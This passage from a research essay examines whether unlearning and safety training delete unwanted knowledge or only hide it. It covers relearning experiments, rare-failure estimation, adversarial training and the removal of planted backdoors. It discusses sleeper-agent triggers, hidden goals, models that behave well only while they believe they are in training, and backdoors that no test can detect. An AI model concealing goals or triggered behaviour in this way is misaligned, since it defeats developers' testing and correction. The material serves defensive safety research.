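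This suggests unlearning along the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues do this with a method called MCU, which removes the dominant directions from the internal values before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient. They used two basic methods, RMU and MLP Breaking, as starting points. The forget set contained questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, on which the original model scored 57.6%. After unlearning the whole set, they retrained each model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%, which they had chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest.

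| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Without either addition, relearning restored about nine tenths or more of the lost accuracy. With the best combination, relearning restored less than a fifth, and the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed within half a point of the original. But MCU on its own made little difference, which is surprising if dominant directions are the main reason unlearning fails. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their loss does not strictly confine the weight changes to minor directions, which may explain why MCU needs to be combined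 with CIR.

Much smaller networks show a similar reversal. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, a 2026 paper, erased one clause of a logical formula from a network and then trained the network on unrelated clauses, after which the erased clause came back. For each neuron, the paper measured how much of the later weight change ran parallel to the change from the erasure. The share was consistently close to 1, which means the later training had mostly undone the erasure.

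### Recovery across eleven unlearned models

Ataee and Triantafillou tested whether a model's internal changes during unlearning predict how much it will relearn. They used Llama-3.1-8B and a benchmark of hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. They measured how sensitive the model's predictions on a body of text are to each weight by averaging the weight's squared gradient over the text. They took this measurement before and after unlearning and calculated the relative size of the difference. They then gave 11 unlearned versions of the model the same amount of relearning. The table groups the unlearning methods by result.

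| Unlearning methods | Change on hazardous text | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | At most 0.08% | At most 0.93% | Less than 1 point |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 6 to 30 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The models in the first group regained nothing because unlearning had hardly changed them, while those in the last group regained almost nothing because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. Low recovery therefore doesn't show that a method deleted anything. In the middle group, RMU had cut accuracy on the hazardous questions by 48% of its original value. If guessing gives 25%, that is a loss of roughly 28 points, and relearning restored 27 points.

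Across all 11 models, recovery tended to rise with the change on hazardous text. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both measures, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Leaving out the three ruined models raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.68, and with only eight models left, a correlation that strong is more likely to arise by chance.

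This correlation is weaker evidence about hidden knowledge than it might seem, because a model can recover only what it lost, and the methods that changed the model least also removed the least. Among the five methods in the middle group, the change on hazardous text varied little while recovery varied fivefold, so the measure hardly distinguishes between methods that worked. The experiment also had no reference model. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that a change in sensitivity could reflect removal, suppression or a different way of expressing the same knowledge.

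### Knowledge that the model was meant to keep

A skeptic can argue that unlearning did delete the specific facts and that a capable model would still recover them quickly. A model that still knows chemistry may be able to work out the rest of what it forgot from a few examples. The objection is strongest against tests that use the same facts for retraining and evaluation, because the retraining can teach those facts again.

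Xiao and colleagues' test with separate facts, which follows a 2024 design by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, addresses much of this objection. One of its forget sets consists of twentieth-century events and their dates. Learning the dates of some events does not let a model infer the dates of others, so if a model retrained on some of the dates also gets the others right, it probably still had them stored. The objection applies more to the cybersecurity questions, because general skill could help a model answer them even when they share little information.

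Whether retraining restores forgotten knowledge also depends on the kind of data used. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten facts restored them, even though it mentioned different people or things. Text that mentioned the same people or things in a different format did not. If the model had been reconstructing the facts from related knowledge, text on the same subject should have helped more. The text with the same structure contained nothing about the forgotten people or things, so it more likely restored a shared way of answering, like the shared weight g in the small network.

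The same paper cites earlier results that don't fit this pattern as neatly. In some, text on a related topic restored forgotten passages, and in others, unrelated text did. The effect probably depends on the model, the unlearning method and what the texts have in common. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that text on a related topic restores knowledge if the text's gradients overlap more with the stored knowledge than with the training that suppressed it. This theory covers only knowledge gained in fine-tuning, because its description of training does not apply to pretraining.

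Where researchers can train a reference model that never saw the forgotten data, comparing how fast it and the unlearned model learn that data can show whether unlearning left knowledge behind. The answer can differ between datasets. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) trained image generators to forget a class of pictures. Their loss includes a penalty that pushes the gradients on the forget set and the retain set toward right angles, so that training on one should disturb the other less. They then compared how fast the unlearned generator and a generator trained only on the retained pictures learned the missing class. The unlearned generator was slower on handwritten digits. It was faster on photographs of celebrities, where the forgotten classes included men and people wearing glasses, and they infer that it still encoded the forgotten pictures.

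The difference may come from how many features the classes share, though this is a guess. A digit can be removed with little effect on the other digits, but a man's face shares most of its features with a woman's, so hiding it may be easier than removing it. The digit result doesn't prove clean deletion either. The unlearned model was slower to relearn the digit than a model that never saw the data, so unlearning left some trace, perhaps by damaging the weights that a new class would use.

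Language models rarely have such a reference because building one means repeating the pretraining. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), Deeb and Roger named the lack of a reliable reference as an open problem. The paper avoids this problem by studying a smaller kind of system, knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent people, places and relationships as lists of numbers to predict facts about them. It gives the unlearned system and a retrained one the same further training, which includes none of the forgotten facts, and compares the results.

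### Remedies that aim at deletion

Siddiqui and colleagues found that two measures based on a classifier's weights could predict its resistance to relearning. One was the distance between the weights before and after unlearning. In the three-weight network, hiding the facts moves the weights about 1.08, and deleting them, with g kept at 1, moves them 1.41. The other was linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays low at every point on a straight line between two sets of weights. Two networks connected this way are, in a sense, variations on the same solution. Siddiqui and colleagues used the finding to design methods that control the weights directly, and they report better resistance than earlier methods.

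Moving the weights a long way can't be sufficient on its own, since a method can do that by wrecking the model, as three of the methods Ataee and Triantafillou tested did. The experiments also used image classifiers, and removing a set of pictures is a narrower task than removing a subject from a language model.

Yang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps negative contributions from growing during unlearning, so that lowering the answer's probability requires weakening the neurons that support it. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, accuracy on the other forgotten facts was 15% for Llama and 5% for Qwen, lower than with any other method they tried. Tran and Woo combine gradient ascent with a step that shrinks every weight slightly and mixes in random noise. Like weight decay, this step changes even weights that get no gradient.

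Developers can also train a model specifically to resist relearning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes a method called TAR, which is intended to keep safeguards in place through thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. At the time, a few steps could remove existing safeguards. Such resistance is useful to developers who publish a model's weights. But slow relearning is weaker evidence of deletion in a model trained to relearn slowly, because the training might have made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it. Tran and Woo's method has the same problem, since they designed it to increase the delay they use to judge it.

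In distillation, a new network (the student) starts from random weights and learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first suppresses knowledge in a teacher with a standard unlearning method, then trains a student on the teacher's outputs. One set of experiments used Korean and English text, and another used arithmetic and English. Each student trained on the original model's pretraining data for the same number of steps, and the paper compares its relearning with that of a model that never saw the unwanted data. The paper claims that distillation makes unlearning more robust.

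The student learns only from the teacher's outputs. In the small network, the teacher's hidden values a₁ and a₂ have no effect on those outputs, so training does not push the student to reproduce them. The same reasoning suggests that a student would not inherit a backdoor if the distillation text never triggers it. Suppression in the teacher has to be thorough, though, because if the teacher still gives the right answer a slightly raised probability, that information passes to the student. Distillation also takes a lot of training: in these experiments, the student needed as many steps as the original pretraining.

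Filtering removes the unwanted material before pretraining begins. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into models whose weights anyone can download. A filtered model is in effect the reference model of the relearning test, so it has no stored content to uncover. Anyone who wants it to have the knowledge must supply that knowledge, through training data or in the prompt. The weak point is the filter, which must find the relevant documents among billions, including harmless ones from which a model could piece together the same facts.

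### From facts to goals

These experiments bear most directly on premise 3 of Belrose and Pope's argument, that training dismantles unwanted circuitry. Researchers trained directly against the unwanted content, yet much of it stayed in the weights. Because the loss depends only on outputs, gradient descent can reduce the loss by suppressing the content instead of deleting it, and suppression can require a smaller change to the weights. Safety training also works through outputs, so a model that has stopped showing a bad disposition may have either lost it or learned to suppress it.

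However, unlearning differs from ordinary training in ways that probably favor hiding knowledge over removing it. It is usually short, and the loss on the retain set penalizes changes to anything the unwanted content shares with useful abilities. Over a much longer run, other tasks might reuse the weights that hold the hidden content, which is closer to what Belrose and Pope have in mind.

Hidden knowledge also differs from a backdoor in what brings it back. An input triggers a backdoor, but in the three-weight network no input can make the facts reappear while g is 0, so someone has to change the weights. A goal hidden that thoroughly would be harmless unless developers trained the model further. They often do, and the results on general instructions and unrelated clauses suggest that even training unrelated to the hidden content can bring it back. Suppression in real models also tends to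 be less complete, and Yang and colleagues cite studies in which prompts alone drew out supposedly unlearned knowledge.

The relearning test works poorly for goals. A model can't guess the date of an obscure event, so a date that returns without being taught must have been stored. But a language model learns about deceit, ambition and revenge from the many stories in its training data, even if it has no disposition to act on that knowledge. A few examples might be enough to make a model act on it, even if the model never had the goal. If the reference model picks up the goal almost as quickly as the model under test, a fast return is only weak evidence that the goal was stored.

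That reference is also harder to build for unwanted goals than for facts. Researchers can leave a known set of documents about a fact out of training, but nobody knows which documents, if any, gave a model an unwanted goal. Researchers can make the comparison if they plant the goal themselves, but a planted goal may be stored differently from one that arose in ordinary training. Filtering the training data is difficult too, because a model that never read about deceit would understand people badly.

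Unlearning facts can also change a model's dispositions. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge by pushing the model's activations on texts about those subjects in a chosen direction. When they used the direction that separates negative from positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B labeled 44.9% of negative film reviews as positive, compared with 13.3% before unlearning and 16.8% after unlearning with a random direction. The forget set contained nothing about films, so training on a narrow subject changed behavior elsewhere, as it did in emergent misalignment. The sentiment-steered model's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, about the level of guessing. Other directions made models more truthful or less inclined to choose stereotypes. Dang and colleagues say that their method may not erase the knowledge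 it targets, and that their models are not robust against attempts to recover it.

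## Adding the missing inputs to training

If training doesn't correct a behavior because no training input triggers it, developers can look for inputs that do and add them to the training data. Pope has argued that developers control all of an AI's data, choose the reward for each of its actions, and can test it after training in "millions of different situations". But at least one test has to expose the dormant behavior before developers know which inputs to add.

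### What a million clean tests can rule out

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and a developer tests it on n inputs chosen at random. The probability that every test is clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n

p ≈ 3/n

After n clean tests, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A million clean tests put the limit at three in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion clean tests.

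Failure rates this low matter because people query language models billions of times a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million failure rate that answers a million queries a day will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

Testing each question once can also miss failures, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

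Part of the rise could come from errors by the classifier that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would have at least one flagged answer. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that such errors were rarer, at least on Olmo's refusals. Harmful answers were thus possible but rare, and reinforcement learning would seldom have sampled them.

The 3/n limit holds only if the tests come from the same distribution as the later uses. For Anthropic's sleeper agents, a million tests without a failure, all with the year given as 2023, would give a correct limit for 2023 prompts but no information about 2024 prompts. More 2023 tests would not help, but a single 2024 test probably would. A developer who suspects that a model's behavior depends on the date, the format or the available tools therefore learns more by varying those conditions than by adding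 random tests.

Random variation is very unlikely to find an arbitrary password, though. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, one random three-word string in 125 trillion matches it. The chance that a million random strings include the trigger is less than one in 100 million.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by drawing from a distribution in which it is common and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal values that made refusals less likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and gave each harmful answer a weight:

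weight = probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the real model and 0.2 under the unsafe one. In 500 samples, the unsafe model produces it about 100 times, and each occurrence has a weight of 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability. If the 500 samples came from the real model instead, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

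In the experiments, this method matched estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Rewording a question without any attempt to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others. The same applies to triggers, since the correct estimate for a question without the trigger may be almost zero.

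Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to forecast the worst question in a much larger set. They estimated the probability that each test question would produce the unwanted behavior and looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of questions. If Q(n) is the probability that only one question in n exceeds, their method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if −log Q is 8 (a probability of 0.03%) for one question in 100 and 4 (1.8%) for one in 1,000, the forecast is 2 (13.5%) for one in 10,000 and 1 (36.8%) for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 questions can therefore suggest that a set of 100,000 will include one that often produces the behavior, even if no test question does so reliably.

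Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, the method underestimated the value for the worst question 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions. They also forecast how often 100,000 system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05. They caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

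To save computing time, most of these forecasts used stand-ins for harm, such as the probability of one particular sentence. Angell and colleagues applied similar forecasting to their estimates of how likely a model is to give any harmful answer, and report that it accurately predicted both average and worst-case harm on new questions.

Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kinds of questions change between testing and release. Their forecast also relies on the highest probabilities rising in a regular way. A password backdoor may not produce this pattern, because adding the password can take the behavior from almost absent to almost certain on every question.

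Some methods estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often random text of a given kind makes a chosen token the top prediction of language models with one, two and four layers. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

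Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the chosen token and used importance sampling to correct for the search. Another recorded the model's final internal values on ordinary inputs and split each set of values into two parts, one of which pointed toward the token. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 recorded sets into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the token. This estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. Searching gave better estimates than recombining, and both were better than ordinary sampling.

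Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same models and found that, for the rarest tokens, the search methods often failed to find a suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. A developer could mistake a zero for evidence of safety. Wu and Hilton had corrected for zeros with an adjustment that used the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

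Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into more common steps. It starts with a set of internal values, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. A one-in-a-million event becomes six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. When they penalized over- and underestimates about equally, their method did better than search on the one- and four-layer models. When they penalized underestimates heavily, recombining did better than their method because recombining tended to overestimate, which is safer when missing a failure is worse than a false alarm.

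*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to complete answers. The method samples from the original model and devotes more of its samples to partly written answers that look likely to lead to the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". Wu and Hilton's results and Parulekar and Liu's results concern very small models and single tokens, whereas a harmful plan would extend over many tokens and perhaps many actions.

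### Training on inputs found by search

An estimate of a failure's probability can also be a training target. Wu and Hilton note that gradient descent can reduce the estimate if it is a smooth function of the weights. When the estimate comes from searching for inputs that make the model fail, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for such inputs and train the model to respond correctly to them.

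A search for the missing inputs can follow the rate at which the loss changes with the input, but only if it starts close enough to the trigger. In the small network used earlier, the output is w·x₁ + v·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5), the wanted output is x₁, and ordinary training leaves w = 1 and v = 3. At the input (1, 0.6), the output is 1.3 and the error is 0.3. The loss changes with x₂ at a rate of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the search raises x₂ and finds worse failures. At (1, 0), the gate is closed and the rate is zero, so the search has no direction to follow. The closed gate therefore blocks the search as well as training.

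Even when a search finds an input that triggers the behavior, training on it may correct the behavior for only a narrow range of inputs. Suppose that training can also change the gate's threshold, t, which starts at 0.5. If the search has found only the input (1, 0.6), the gate passes 0.1, so the gradient for v is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, while the gradient for t is −0.3 × 3 = −0.9. Gradient descent raises t thirty times as fast as it lowers v. If ordinary examples keep w at 1, training ends with t at 0.6, which narrows the trigger, and v at about 2.998, almost unchanged. The network answers (1, 0.6) correctly, but its output on (1, 1) is still 2.2 instead of 1.

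Similar narrowing happened in language models trained without a search for failures. Training on clean text made Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor more specific to its exact trigger, and after ordinary chat training, some of Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved mainly in the coding format. A model that passes every adversarial test may therefore still have the unwanted behavior, with a narrower trigger. Wu and Hilton also note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. A fairer check uses a search method that the developers did not use in training.

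### Disturbing the network instead of the input

Developers can also activate a dormant part of a network directly. In latent adversarial training, they disturb the model's internal values while it processes a training input, and train it to respond correctly anyway. Suppose developers add 0.5 to the output of the small network's gate on the ordinary input (1, 0). The output becomes 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the error is 1.5, so the gradient for v is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If training alternates between disturbed and undisturbed copies of this input, w ends at 1 and v at 0, which removes the behavior even though the trigger never appears in training.

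*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses disturbances designed to bring out particular unwanted behaviors in language models. It reports that this made refusal training much more effective against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, with little or no loss of ordinary performance. Wu and Hilton observe that such training can work even when searching for inputs is hard. More recent support for the premise comes from Angell and colleagues' unsafe models, in which adding a single vector to the internal values made rare harmful answers common enough to count.

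The developers do not need to know the trigger, but they need to know what behavior they want to bring out. They can describe some behaviors in advance, such as complying with a request for a bomb recipe, but they may not be able to describe what a hidden goal would lead a model to do. The disturbances can also put the network into internal states that no real input would produce, so some training could go toward correcting failures that would never occur.

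Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, removed backdoors from image classifiers without choosing a behavior to bring out. They multiplied each neuron's weights and threshold by a factor close to 1, choosing the factors that most increased the loss on clean pictures. In an ordinary network, this noise led to mistakes of many kinds. In a network with a backdoor, it sent pictures of every kind toward the attacker's chosen label, which suggests that it had activated the backdoor. They then fine-tuned the network with the loss

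ordinary loss + 0.5 × loss with the noise added

on a set of clean pictures equal to 5% of the training data.

In the small network, an ordinary input with x₂ = 0.4 gives the gate 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the gate stays closed. If the noise raises the weight on x₂ from 1 to 1.3 and lowers the threshold to 0.35, the gate receives 0.52 − 0.35 = 0.17 and opens. The output then has an error, and v gets a gradient. If x₂ were 0, changing the weight and threshold by less than 100% would not open the gate. Such noise therefore triggers behaviors that ordinary inputs come close to triggering, and may miss the rest.

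The table shows how often five planted backdoors worked in a standard classifier for small photographs.

| Trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning on clean pictures | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch on the picture | 99.41% | 87.81% | 1.97% |
| Faint second picture laid over it | 100.00% | 99.99% | 4.10% |
| Slight warping | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.91% |
| Pattern that differs for each picture | 97.88% | 0.46% | 1.48% |
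| Reduced color detail | 99.93% | 4.46% | 2.58% |
| Average | 99.32% | 38.76% | 2.21% |

Almost all of BAN's improvement over fine-tuning came from the patch and the faint picture. Fine-tuning had already nearly eliminated the other three backdoors, which conflicts with Xu and colleagues' statement that clean data do not activate a backdoor and so cannot remove it effectively. On two larger sets of photographs, they tested only those three, and neither method was consistently better. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 93.80% to 92.43% after BAN and to 93.40% after fine-tuning. BAN's success against the patch and the faint picture is good evidence that disturbing weights can correct a behavior that clean inputs leave in place, but only for image classifiers and planted triggers.

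### Training out one trigger to remove another

Developers would need to add fewer missing inputs to training if correcting one dormant behavior also corrected others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, published in June 2026, tested this by planting eight backdoors in language models and removing them one at a time. The backdoors came in four pairs, which made the model switch to French or German, write positive or negative text, write in capitals or lowercase, or state that its name was Bob or Alice. Each trigger was a different sequence of three unusual words.

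The six models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families and had about 1 to 8 billion weights. The researchers planted backdoors in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models by continuing their pretraining for 50 steps, with 1% of the documents devoted to each backdoor. Gaperon's developers had already planted French and German backdoors during its original pretraining. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 more steps on ordinary text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the documents without changing the text that followed. These documents, about 200 in total, taught the model to ignore the trigger.

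In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, the trigger-free control run also lasted 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. The backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B worked as before after this run, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the loss of backdoor behavior in the other runs.

Removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged, and removing backdoors of other kinds did little to "Bob" or "Alice". In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lowercase backdoor, which the researchers had planted later, also weakened both language backdoors, so removing one backdoor can weaken another from an earlier stage of training.

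To explain the uneven results, the researchers measured how directly removing each backdoor changed the model's internal values on text containing its trigger. They then measured how closely removing a different backdoor matched the size and location of those changes. A backdoor tended to survive another's removal until the match was close enough, then failed abruptly. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and the backdoor's remaining success rate was between about 0.7 and 0.95. This fits the idea that training affects a dormant behavior through shared weights, but developers cannot use the measure to predict the effect on an unknown backdoor, because it requires the backdoor's trigger.

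Because the triggers were similar, the study is limited in what it can show about unknown ones. A model might have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three words. The researchers also tried replacing the words that triggered the positive-text backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor had a noticeable effect on the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji-triggered one. They suggest that developers plant backdoors of their own and remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. They acknowledge that an attacker could respond by designing a backdoor whose removal requires different changes.

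The study gives more reason for optimism about removing several planted passwords than about removing a hidden goal, because a model that learns to ignore strange words has no obvious reason to change how it judges its situation. Correcting one behavior helped correct another most when the two had changed the model in similar ways, so developers would do better to remove planted behaviors that resemble the one they fear.

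### Conditions that developers cannot find or stage

Wu and Hilton propose a way to check for a model that behaves well only while it believes it is in training. Developers would define a distribution of inputs that gives a nonzero probability to anything the model might meet after release, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over that distribution. They would have to define catastrophe so strictly that the model could not cause one by accident, or harmless errors would dominate the estimate. Nobody has shown that such an estimate is feasible for a large model, and even a low estimate might not be reassuring, because a condition that is very rare in the distribution could be common after release.

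Deliberate concealment is a harder problem. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The probability of any particular code is still easy to estimate, because the codes behave like random numbers. If an attacker made such a code the trigger, a very low estimate would be correct for random inputs but would not protect against the attacker, who knows the right input. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of model backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

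Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic lock by accident. If nobody planted the behavior, a more plausible obstacle is that it depends on a condition developers can't reproduce. They can write a future date in a prompt, but they can't supply the real news of that year, and a capable model might notice that the money in a simulated bank account is not real. Anthropic's success in correcting agents through chats about ethical dilemmas suggests that training does not always have to reproduce the dangerous situation. But developers who relied on such a correction would still need a realistic version of the situation to test whether it had worked.
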